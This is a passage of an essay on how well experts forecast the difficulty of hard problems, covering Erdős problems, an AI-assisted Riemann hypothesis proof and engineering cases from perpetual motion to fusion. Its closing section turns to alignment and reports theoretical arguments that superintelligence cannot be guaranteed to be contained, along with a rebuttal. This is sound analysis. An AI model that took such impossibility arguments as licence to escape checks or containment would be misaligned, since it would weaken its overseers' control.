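One respondent proposed a rule for such forecasts: a prediction about x years from now deserves a confidence below 1/ln x. That allows at most 43% for a forecast ten years ahead and 23% for one eighty years ahead. (A reader of the blog noted that for forecasts of less than 2.7 years the limit is above 100%.)

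Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős offered a token $10 or $25 for solving some of his problems and up to thousands of dollars for those he considered important or difficult. Because a prize could reflect either importance or difficulty, it is hard to score as a forecast of difficulty. He offered $500 each for the unit distance problem, the distinct distances problem and the Collatz conjecture, which says that you always reach 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. But Gowers guesses that the unit distance problem was much less difficult than the distinct distances problem, and Erdős himself said of the Collatz conjecture that mathematics was not ready for such problems.

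### Epoch AI's notability tiers

The research organisation Epoch AI has produced a more useful record. Its collection FrontierMath: Open Problems had 50 problems by the end of July 2026, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. Working mathematicians propose the problems, which must have resisted serious attempts. An editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik then reviews them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four tiers:

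| Tier | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Posed at least 10 years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it, but no large research programme has made it a priority |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical output were this good |
| Major advance | A typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would want to understand at least the outline |
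| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know, and it could be one of the year's best results |

These tiers rank significance, and only the lowest tier's definition includes how much work people have done on a problem. A top-tier problem could have a short solution that everybody missed. When the board was unsure, it chose the lower tier, because downgrading a problem after it was solved would be disappointing.

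Epoch AI has nevertheless admitted some errors of expert judgement. In March 2026 it dropped a problem after deciding that no solution would be publishable in its own right. The problem's page describes an AI-generated solution. In July it removed a problem about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) because, "in hindsight", it did not meet the minimum bar for notability. Removing these problems makes the list look better judged than it originally was, so a fair score of the tiers would include them.

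Two solutions came in August. One was to the inverse Galois problem for the Mathieu group M₂₃, which asks for a polynomial whose roots have a particular, very unusual set of symmetries. The other was a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Epoch AI provisionally credited the matrix to AI. It first credited the M₂₃ result to people, because one of its authors said nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but did not work alone.

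The board members did not claim to know which problems were hard. Bloom wrote in his commentary for Epoch AI that mathematicians had often misjudged difficulty, and often learned this when someone found a surprisingly simple proof. Litt thought that many of the problems could be evaluated only in retrospect. Epoch AI states that nobody can know in advance which of the problems, if any, need new theory.

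Romik expected AI to produce at least one dramatic mathematical result within a year, and he was right. He also expected any breakthrough proofs for at least that year to be fairly short, and mostly counterexamples or rare objects. This second forecast fit the results up to that summer well, including the unit distance and Jacobian counterexamples, but it failed within months.

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

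Bloom also chose the problems for a second collection, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). He went through the 652 problems then open on his website and picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting. His selections became 68 conjectures written in Lean. Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

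Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

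Conjecture 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, form such a set, but 3, 5, 6, 7 also works and has a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but the model showed that it can fall below any fixed fraction.

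Conjecture 74 was much easier for the model. It concerns infinite networks in which, after removing a few links from any finite piece, you can colour its points with two colours so that linked points differ. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of removed links grew with the size of the piece. But three colours are always enough if that number grows slowly enough. The argument is elementary. The model disproved the conjecture six times, once for $47, and Adamczewski and Bloom think the disproofs contain three distinct arguments. Yet a specialist had included the conjecture in a list of the hardest-looking problems.

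A Google DeepMind team had run an AI agent on all 353 Erdős statements available in a formal language in May, without selecting for difficulty. It solved nine, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68, or 2.9%. Bloom's selection may still have made a difference despite the similar rates, because GPT-6 Astra was a later and probably much stronger system.

Four models solved none of the 68 problems Bloom chose, but this doesn't establish that those problems were harder than the unselected statements either. If they were no harder, a model with a 2.5% success rate would still have had a 17% chance of solving none. Four such results would be stronger evidence if the models failed independently, but similar models tend to fail on the same problems. A proper comparison would test one model on both groups with the same budget.

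### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers s for which the sum does not converge. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros lie on the line of complex numbers with real part ½.

This matters because the zeros determine how irregularly the primes are distributed. A standard formula estimates that there are 37,607,950,281 primes below 10¹², which is 38,263 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at this size is at most about 1.1 million, roughly the square root of 10¹². If any zero were off the line, the formula would have much larger errors for some larger numbers.

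### What forecasters expected

In November 2025, 65 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of April 2044 for a proof, according to a list beside casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021). Half of their probability lay between June 2030 and February 2075. In the same month, a list beside isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) showed a median more than 15 years later, December 2059, from 21 forecasters on a related Metaculus question.

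The predicted dates moved closer in 2026, but slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Metaculus median was still in the 2040s in July. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reports that the median was 2035 a few days before the announcement on 20 November, and that Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. Williams adds that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that anybody would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users rarely update their forecasts, so the date they really expected was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

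Claude did worse than the people. When asked about a 40-day window, it put the chance of a proof at 0.05% and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. The 2035 median corresponds to even odds of a proof within nine years. If the yearly chance is constant, that implies about 0.8% for 40 days, roughly 17 times Claude's figure.

In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. The October release brought it closer, with a proof that no zero lies more than ⅜ from the line, which excludes all zeros with real part above 0.875. Number theorists had expected such a result to come before a full proof, and would have welcomed a far weaker one. On a problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics, even excluding zeros with real part above 0.99999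 counts as progress. The October result was therefore a recognisable warning, but it came only 45 days before the full proof was announced.

Aaronson was one of the few who took it as a warning. At a dinner on 19 November, somebody asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and mentioned the October result. He read the news of the proof the next morning.

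### How the proof works

Alpöge and Claude released the proof as 175,187 Lean files totaling about 17 million lines. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after volunteers had compared the theorem with the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis and run the proof through several independent checkers. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, and so on.

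*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps:

1. Compare a weighted sum over the primes up to x with its expected value. The hard estimate shows that certain combinations of such sums never exceed the expected value by much more than √x, for any x between Y and Y^1.5, where Y can be as large as one likes.
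2. A zero with real part above ½ would make this impossible, so there are none.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line. Any zero to the left would have a partner to the right, so there are none on the left either.

The idea for the hard estimate comes from a related problem that mathematicians solved long ago, the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove cases of it. He built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every point he wanted to count on the curve. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each point, there can be at most 100 points.

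The method did not carry over to the original hypothesis because it uses repeated zeros, which depend on derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivatives. Alpöge and Claude imitated the repetition with "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of about √x theta lifts for primes up to x.

According to a timeline Mowshowitz describes, the work began with a determinant related to Stepanov's method in OpenAI's October release and finished 41 days later, on 16 November.

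### Does the length show that it was hard?

The seventeen million lines of code are weaker evidence than they seem that the Riemann hypothesis was extremely hard. Adrien (2026), in *Hypothèse de Riemann*, reports that Alpöge later admitted that much of the code was superfluous and said he had been joking when he mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof by a factor of more than 200, to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact version passed all the checks. If a page of ordinary mathematics takes 50 to 100 lines of Lean, this version would fill very roughly 800 to 1,500 pages. Part of that length comes from published theorems that Lean's mathematical library did not yet contain, so the new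 argument may be much shorter.

Nobody had written a complete version for human readers by early December. Rubinstein's 265-page draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not fully prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the main arithmetic bound.

Even the compact version draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. If so, the proof was not a trick that everybody had overlooked, Hilbert's generation could not have found it, and specialists were right that the problem needed a great deal of mathematics. But they were wrong about how long it would take to assemble that mathematics once AI could help.

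A common reaction to the proof is that a problem solved sooner than expected may simply have been easier than expected. Häggström considers this a way of avoiding the conclusion that AI has become very capable. Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI, accepted the suggestion but replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected. "Easier than expected" can mean that the proof needed less mathematics than people thought, or that the tools were better than they thought. The evidence on the Riemann hypothesis favours the second explanation.

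### Ranking, dating and naming the missing idea

A forecaster can be good at ranking problems by hardness and bad at predicting dates. The six Millennium problems that were still open in early 2026 allow a small test of ranking. In February, Manifold's *Which Millenium Problems will be among the last 3 to be solved?*, a play-money prediction market, gave these odds of being among the last three:

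| Problem | Chance of being among the last three | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|
| P versus NP | 67% | Open |
| Hodge conjecture | 64% | Open |
| Riemann hypothesis | 58% | Solved |
| Yang–Mills and mass gap | 46% | Open |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer | 34% | Open |
| Navier–Stokes | 17% | Solved |

MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* still listed the Navier–Stokes solution as proposed. If we count Navier–Stokes as solved, we can pair each of the two solved problems with each of the four open ones. The market ordered six of the eight pairs correctly, including all four with Navier–Stokes. In the other two, traders wrongly expected the Riemann hypothesis to outlast problems that are still open. A random ranking would do at least this well 27% of the time, so the result is at most mild evidence of skill.

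Predictions of when problems would be solved have been much less reliable. Washington was right about Fermat, but almost everybody predicted too late a date for the Riemann hypothesis, including people who had watched AI solve Navier–Stokes two months earlier. Forecasts can also move too far. Mowshowitz reports that the odds on a real-money market that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. He thinks the old figure was too low and has no strong opinion on the new one, but he considers the market's 16% chance of a verified solution within 37 days too high.

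Experts seem better at describing the kind of idea a solution needs, though their descriptions are often too vague to be proved wrong. Hilbert was right that Fermat's last theorem needed new methods. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. The proof seems to fit the second description, since it connects Stepanov's method to the theory of theta lifts, but most solutions of famous problems would fit one of his two descriptions.

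The solved counterpart for curves was a more specific clue, but experts disagreed about its value. A commenter on Gasarch's 2022 post argued that the original hypothesis lacks the main tool that works for curves, and that the whole community may have been fooling itself. The 2026 proof derives from one of the arguments for curves, so the clue was good. Anyone who had trusted it would have known roughly where to look, but not how to replace the missing derivatives or how long that would take.

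### Are problems that are hard for people also hard for AI?

Experts have broadly been able to predict which problems would last. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished problems that its contributors have already solved with short proofs. In its second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. Success rates were around 3% on Erdős problems that people had not solved. The systems, budgets and grading differed, but those differences don't easily explain a gap between 70% and 3%.

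Among problems that nobody has solved, how hard a problem seems to people is a weaker guide to how hard it is for AI. Some are open because few people have tried them, and Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved first were obscure and had solutions close to well-known techniques. The subject also matters. Quanta Magazine reports that number theory, combinatorics and graph theory have been more accessible to language models than other areas.

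A reputation for hardness can also keep a problem open. Scientific American described the effect on people in its headline *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Alpöge had planned since his student days to wait decades before working on the Riemann hypothesis. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price saw something similar in an AI model when they used GPT-5.2 on Erdős problems in late 2025. It made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, and they had more success when they made the problem seem easier than it was.

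## Do engineering dead ends announce themselves?

Engineers can rarely prove that a method will fail. They judge how hard a goal is mostly from what happens when people try to build things, and partly from a few physical laws. This evidence has sometimes given good warnings, but experts have also dismissed a goal weeks before somebody reached it and promised breakthroughs that came decades late.

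### Perpetual motion

Around 1150 the Indian mathematician Bhaskara described a wheel meant to turn forever, driven by mercury in its hollow spokes. Villard de Honnecourt drew a European version in the 13th century, with hinged mallets around the rim. On one side the mallets swing farther from the axle, which gives them more leverage, but fewer mallets are on that side at any moment. Over a full turn every mallet returns to its starting height, so the falling mallets release only as much energy as it takes to lift them, and friction stops the wheel.

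This explanation relies on the conservation of energy, which physicists established only in the 1840s. Some of them had long treated the failure of perpetual motion machines as a fact about nature and reasoned from it. In 1586 Simon Stevin imagined a closed chain of evenly spaced balls hanging over a triangular block, with four balls on a long slope and two on a slope half as long. If the four pulled harder than the two, the chain would slide around forever. Stevin thought this absurd and concluded that the two sides balance, which gives the correct law for weights on slopes. Hermann von Helmholtz also started from the impossibility of perpetual motion when he argued for the conservation of energy in 1847. The Paris Academy had stopped examining perpetual motion machines 72 years earlier.

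The repeated failures to build a perpetual motion machine were convincing evidence of a dead end because no attempt came closer than the ones before it. Better bearings kept a wheel turning longer, but no wheel ever did more work than the push that started it. If the machines had produced a little more energy each decade, the same number of failures would have been much weaker evidence.

Even after the laws were known, people could overlook them. Around 1880 John Gamgee proposed a ship's engine for the US Navy that would boil liquid ammonia with heat from seawater. The engine would have conserved energy but violated the second law of thermodynamics, then about 30 years old, because the ammonia vapour would have had to turn back into liquid without anything colder to cool it. Benjamin Isherwood, a senior naval engineer, recommended the engine.

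### Communication over noisy channels

In communication, the limit was known before engineers reached it. Shannon's 1948 theorem limits a channel of bandwidth W to W log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second, where S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal power 1,000 times the noise power can carry at most about 30,000 bits per second.

Shannon also proved that codes can approach the limit. A long code chosen at random will almost certainly work if it stays below the limit. But the obvious way to decode it is to compare the received signal with every possible message, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 bits. So engineers knew that good codes existed and how far their existing codes were from the limit, but not whether anyone could build a practical decoder.

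Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, trace how the gap closed. They measure it in decibels (dB), which here express how much more signal power a scheme uses than the limit requires. Three decibels is a factor of two. The Mariner figure below follows from their data on its code:

| Scheme | Gap to the limit | Power used, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No coding | 7.8 dB | 6 times |
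| Code for the Mariner probes, 1969 | 6.8 dB | 4.8 times |
| NASA standard, 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 times |
| Turbo codes, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 times |
| Low-density parity-check code, 2001, simulated | 0.04 dB | 1.01 times |

If the gap had shrunk in a straight line from 7.8 dB in 1948 through 2.5 dB in 1977, when the Voyager probes used the NASA standard, it would have reached zero in 1991. That is close to when turbo codes arrived, but partly by luck, because progress came in jumps. The gap was informative because an engineer could use it at any date to see how much improvement was still possible.

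Some specialists misjudged the prospects anyway. At a workshop in Florida in 1971, Ned Weldon gave a talk that became famous for its thesis that "coding is dead". He compared coding theorists to rats in an overcrowded pen. Costello and Forney think algebraic coding, which then dominated the field, had run out of room for progress, rather than coding as a whole. Its practitioners tried to make any two valid messages differ in as many places as possible. Their decoders usually rounded each received signal to 0 or 1 before correcting errors, which discards information about how reliable each bit is and reduces performance by 2 to 3 dB.

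Turbo codes keep that information. The transmitter sends the message with two sets of check bits, scrambling the order of the message bits before calculating the second set. Two decoders each estimate how likely every bit is to be 1. They exchange estimates repeatedly, passing on only information the other doesn't already have. These are poor codes by the standard of the algebraic school, because some encoded messages differ in only a few places.

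The circuit designer Claude Berrou and his colleagues presented turbo codes in Geneva in 1993. Many specialists assumed the team had made a 3 dB error, but other laboratories confirmed the results within a year. Researchers then rediscovered low-density parity-check codes, which Robert Gallager had invented around 1960. These codes were too complex for the electronics of the 1960s and 1970s, but Costello and Forney find it harder to explain why the field kept ignoring them until the mid-1990s.

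The failures of algebraic coding resembled those on the unit distance problem, since most attempts shared an unnecessary goal. The known limit made this easier to detect, because it showed that better codes existed. It did not show how much computation decoding them would take, which became clear only gradually, and later work reduced the amount further. *Expansion Coding for Channel and Source Coding* (2015) notes that polar codes, a newer type, provably reach the limit on an important class of channels with little computation.

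### Powered flight

Birds show that flight breaks no physical law, but the astronomer Simon Newcomb doubted that people could build a useful flying machine. In articles published in 1901 and October 1903, he argued that doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. He thought success might require a new metal or a new force of nature. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks after the second article appeared.

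The scaling law is correct and does make large aircraft harder to build, but it can't rule out a particular machine without figures for materials and engines. Otto Lilienthal's gliders of the 1890s had about 13 square metres of wing and weighed about 100 kilograms with the pilot, or 7.7 kilograms per square metre. The Wrights' 1903 aircraft had 47 square metres of wing and weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, or 7.2 kilograms per square metre, slightly less than Lilienthal's gliders. Samuel Langley flew an unpiloted steam-powered model for about a kilometre in 1896. Piloted flight and powered flight had therefore each been achieved separately before Newcomb wrote.

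Wilbur Wright was just as pessimistic for a while. In 1908 he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. They had just tested a glider that was hard to control and produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 wing shapes. They concluded that a standard figure for air pressure, which engineers had used since the 18th century, was about 50% too high.

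In a lecture in Chicago in September 1901, Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into wings, engines, and balancing and steering. He thought wings and engines were already good enough and control was the missing part. He estimated that Lilienthal, the most experienced glider pilot before his fatal crash in 1896, had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. The long record of failed attempts therefore included very little practice at control, the hardest part.

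The Wrights controlled their gliders by twisting the wings, which gave one side more lift than the other. In 1902 this sometimes made the glider swing toward the lower wing and slide into the ground. They fixed this by making the tail movable and linking it to the wings. On 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

The experts were too pessimistic here, and a forecaster could have doubted them at the time. Newcomb had not identified any part of the task that nobody could do. Wilbur had correctly identified the missing part, but he made his forecast just after a bad season, before he knew why the lift was so low.

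### Controlled fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and no known law prevents its use in a power station. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot, which makes it a plasma, a gas of charged particles. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how dense and hot the plasma must be, and how long it must keep its energy, to yield a useful surplus. Researchers often multiply these three quantities and call the result the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, call such conditions only one of many equally important factors in whether fusion will become commercially viable.

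In January 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, had probably achieved fusion in a hot plasma. John Cockcroft, who headed the laboratory, said he was 90% certain and expected commercial power in about twenty years. Basil Rose then measured the energies of the neutrons leaving the machine and found that the energies varied with direction. Fusion caused by heat would have sent out neutrons evenly, so the result meant that instabilities had accelerated some of the nuclei. Harwell withdrew the claim in May.

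Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, compile the results since then. Temperatures are in keV, units of about 11.6 million degrees, and energy gain is fusion energy divided by the energy delivered to the fuel or its target:

| Experiment | Date | Temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA | 1957 | 0.09 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | Negligible |
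| T-3, Soviet tokamak | 1969 | 0.3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | Negligible |
| TFTR, US tokamak | 1995 | 43 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.16 |
| NIF, US laser facility | August 2017 | 4.5 | 1.7 × 10²² | 0.03 |
| NIF | August 2021 | 10.9 | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.69 |
| ITER, international tokamak | Projected for 2039 | 20 | 7.4 × 10²¹ | |

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines plasma with magnets and a current through the plasma. From 1969 to 1995, the best triple product in tokamaks doubled about every 1.7 years. At that pace, tokamaks would have reached ITER's projected value by about 2001. But the tokamak record in the table still dates from 1995, largely because further progress required much bigger and more expensive machines. The rate at which a measured gap is closing is therefore a good guide only while each further step stays affordable.

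The triple product is also a flawed measure. The 2017 and 2021 NIF shots had nearly the same triple product, but the hotter one released over 20 times as much energy for each unit of laser energy. Wurzel and Hsu warn that temperature can't be traded off against density and time. Once a laser experiment ignites, the measure stops being useful because the burning fuel blows itself apart sooner.

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF) ran the first controlled fusion experiment with a gain above one, producing 1.5 times as much energy as its lasers delivered. By April 2025 its gain had reached 4.13. But the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver about two, so the facility uses far more energy than it produces. The highest gain in a tokamak is 0.63, which the European machine JET reached in 1997.

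No fusion plant supplied electricity to a grid in 2026. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a US company, was about to start a tokamak called SPARC. It expected SPARC to produce more fusion energy than was used to heat the plasma, as Shankland explained that August in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026). ITER, another tokamak, had cost an estimated €22 billion and was still under construction. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the last two sections of its ring should be in place by mid-2027.

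### When new obstacles keep appearing

Cockcroft's twenty years ended in 1978, and it had become clear by then that solving one problem in fusion tended to reveal another:

1. Plasmas in the 1950s bent and hit the walls almost immediately. Adding a magnetic field along the plasma made them more stable.
2. They then leaked much faster than theory predicted. Tokamaks reduced the leak, as a British team confirmed in 1969 by measuring the temperature in T-3 with a laser.
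3. The current in a tokamak heats the plasma less effectively as it gets hotter, so researchers added particle beams and radio waves. With this extra heating, the plasma lost its energy faster.
4. In 1982 a German team discovered a state called H-mode, in which the plasma keeps its energy about twice as long. H-mode usually comes with bursts at the plasma's edge that can damage the wall.

Researchers are still working on the obstacles to fusion power. World Nuclear News' *Latest MAST Upgrade experiments achieve milestones* (2026) reports that researchers using a British tokamak overcame instabilities that stood in the way of commercial fusion while reaching the machine's highest plasma pressure so far. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) describes a Swiss model that reliably predicts how much heating H-mode requires, which physicists had been unable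 to do for more than 40 years.

A simple model estimates how likely the next obstacle in such a sequence is to be the last. It assumes that removing an obstacle reveals another with a fixed but unknown probability, and that every value of this probability is equally likely at the start. After k obstacles have each led to another, the chance that the next one is the last is 1/(k + 2). This chance is one in two before anyone has removed an obstacle, and one in eight after six. The model also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing about the obstacles except how many have been removed.

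In practice, whether removing obstacles improves the result matters more than whether new ones keep appearing. The fusion triple product rose almost a millionfold between ZETA and TFTR even as new obstacles appeared, so researchers were getting through a long list. Inventors of perpetual motion machines also replaced one fault with another, but their wheels still produced no net work.

The pattern wrongly suggested that powered flight was a dead end. The Wrights' 1901 glider produced too little lift, and their 1902 glider slid sideways. They found no usable theory of propellers and had to develop their own. Their engine block broke during a test in February 1903, and propeller shafts failed twice in November. The obstacles showed no sign of running out that month, yet the aircraft flew in December. Each fault was specific, and the brothers could usually find its cause within weeks.

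A barrier theorem also shows what a successful method must do differently, which a series of obstacles doesn't. The closest engineering counterpart is a calculation that covers many designs at once. In 1995 Todd Rider of MIT published one for fusion devices that keep their fuel far from thermal equilibrium, for example by firing beams of nuclei at each other. He found that most such devices would use more power to keep the fuel in that state than they could gain from fusion, unless someone found a very efficient way to recycle the power. His result doesn't apply to tokamaks, whose fuel is close to equilibrium, just as the relativization barrier doesn't apply to proofs that examine how an algorithm works.

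A series of new obstacles is therefore the more common but weaker warning. It shows that people have underestimated the number of steps and probably still do, but not that any step is out of reach.

### Machine vision and translation

New obstacles can't serve as a warning if nobody has built enough to run into them. In July 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a plan, the Summer Vision Project, for student workers to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. The program was to separate the objects in a picture from the background, starting with balls, bricks and cylinders and moving on to things like tools and cups. The final goal was to name the objects. Papert chose the task partly because it seemed to divide into pieces that people could work on separately.

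Papert's proposal was less ambitious than the version people often retell, in which he planned to solve vision in a summer. Even so, recognizing everyday objects in ordinary photographs took until the 2010s. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, made errors on about 15% of the images in a standard contest, compared with 26% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best networks made fewer errors on that test than a trained person.

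The project's task was hard but did not look hard. In 1966 there were few failed attempts to learn from and no measured gap. People recognize a cup without effort, which was a misleading reason for confidence. The roboticist Hans Moravec later observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, and hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving.

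Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made the opposite error about translation. He had been the first full-time researcher on machine translation, and by 1960 he had concluded that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible. His example was a short story about a boy who finds his toy box, with the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that "pen" means an enclosure for a child here, because a toy box doesn't fit in a writing pen. His argument had three steps:

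1. Good translation requires choosing the right meaning of such words.
2. This often depends on facts about the world, which a dictionary and a grammar don't contain.
3. Nobody could give a machine all those facts, because there is no limit to how many it might need.

The first two steps were right, and they explain why programs based on dictionaries and grammar rules kept producing poor translations. Like a barrier, they rule out one family of methods. The third step went further and wrongly claimed that the task was impossible. Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to write the facts down for the machine, but language models learn enough of them by training on huge amounts of text. They now handle his sentence easily and translate ordinary text between major languages well without a human editor.

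Bar-Hillel's argument was wrong that the goal was out of reach, but it was an excellent warning that translation would take far more effort than enthusiasts expected. In 1954 Léon Dostert of Georgetown University had predicted that machine translation might be practical in important fields within three to five years. He and IBM had just demonstrated a program with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, using Russian sentences they had selected for it.

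### What cheap, safe and repeatable tests reveal

The Wrights flew their 1902 glider at least 700 times in about two months, mostly low over soft sand, where a crash rarely did much harm. Langley's team launched his full-sized aircraft only twice, in October and December 1903, and it fell into the Potomac both times. His project cost the War Department $50,000, while the Wrights spent about $1,000 of their own money. Because both crashes happened at launch, Langley had hardly any evidence about whether his machine could fly or a pilot could control it.

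Engineers can learn where the difficulty lies from failed tests only if the tests are cheap, safe and repeatable. Tests must be cheap enough to run many times, and safe enough that people survive a failure and can learn from it, as Lilienthal did not. Repeatability lets engineers change one part at a time and attribute any difference in the result to that change. Under these conditions, they can identify a hard part of the problem because it still fails after the other parts work, as the Wrights did with control.

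Coding researchers had an even better test, which was simulation. To measure an error rate of one bit in 100,000, they could simulate about ten million bits and count roughly a hundred errors. Any laboratory with a computer could therefore check the claims about turbo codes without relying on Berrou's reputation. Claims of perpetual motion are also easy to test, and US patent examiners can ask for a working model, which they rarely ask of other applicants.

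Fusion researchers can run small experiments often, but tests near reactor conditions are scarce. After setting its record for energy gain in 1997, JET did not run another major campaign with reactor fuel until 2021. A design error in ITER could take years and billions of euros to correct. Fusion has therefore taken so long partly because learning from large experiments is slow and expensive. This makes fusion harder in the sense of total effort, but it does not show that the physics is especially obscure.

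One remedy is to test the most doubtful part separately. Reviewers of the early plans for SPARC worried mainly about its magnets, according to Shankland, so the company built and tested a large prototype in 2021, before building the rest of the machine. By August 2026 it had tested 13 of the production magnets, with consistent results. SPARC can also try for a gain of one using either its strongest magnetic field or a weaker field with H-mode. The magnet tests removed an important doubt, but they can't show how the plasma will behave.

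Small tests can also mislead if they leave out the hard part. Dostert's selected sentences avoided most of the ambiguities Bar-Hillel worried about, and pictures of bricks on a plain background avoid most of the difficulty of seeing. Present fusion machines also leave out known difficulties. A power station will have to make its own tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen used as fuel, and its walls will have to withstand years of intense neutron radiation. Nobody has yet tested either under the full conditions of a working reactor, so even a complete success for SPARC would leave much of their difficulty unmeasured.

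## Which hardness signals has the alignment problem shown?

The alignment problem is how to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is mainly an engineering goal, but researchers have stated parts of it precisely enough to prove theorems about them. By late 2026, they had proved several impossibility theorems, identified one obstacle that works much like a barrier theorem, and seen some series of attempts fail in similar ways.

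### A checker for every program

The best-known impossibility argument uses a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what a program does, rather than how it is written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind. "Never does anything unsafe" is such a property, however one defines "unsafe".

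The proof starts by assuming that a checker could always tell whether a program will ever do something unsafe. To find out whether some harmless program Q eventually stops, someone could write a new program that runs Q and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when Q stops, so the checker could also tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and concluded that nobody can guarantee its containment. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, objects that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while developers need to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem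 has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection and assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its work, but CSER replies that developers could build one that doesn't.

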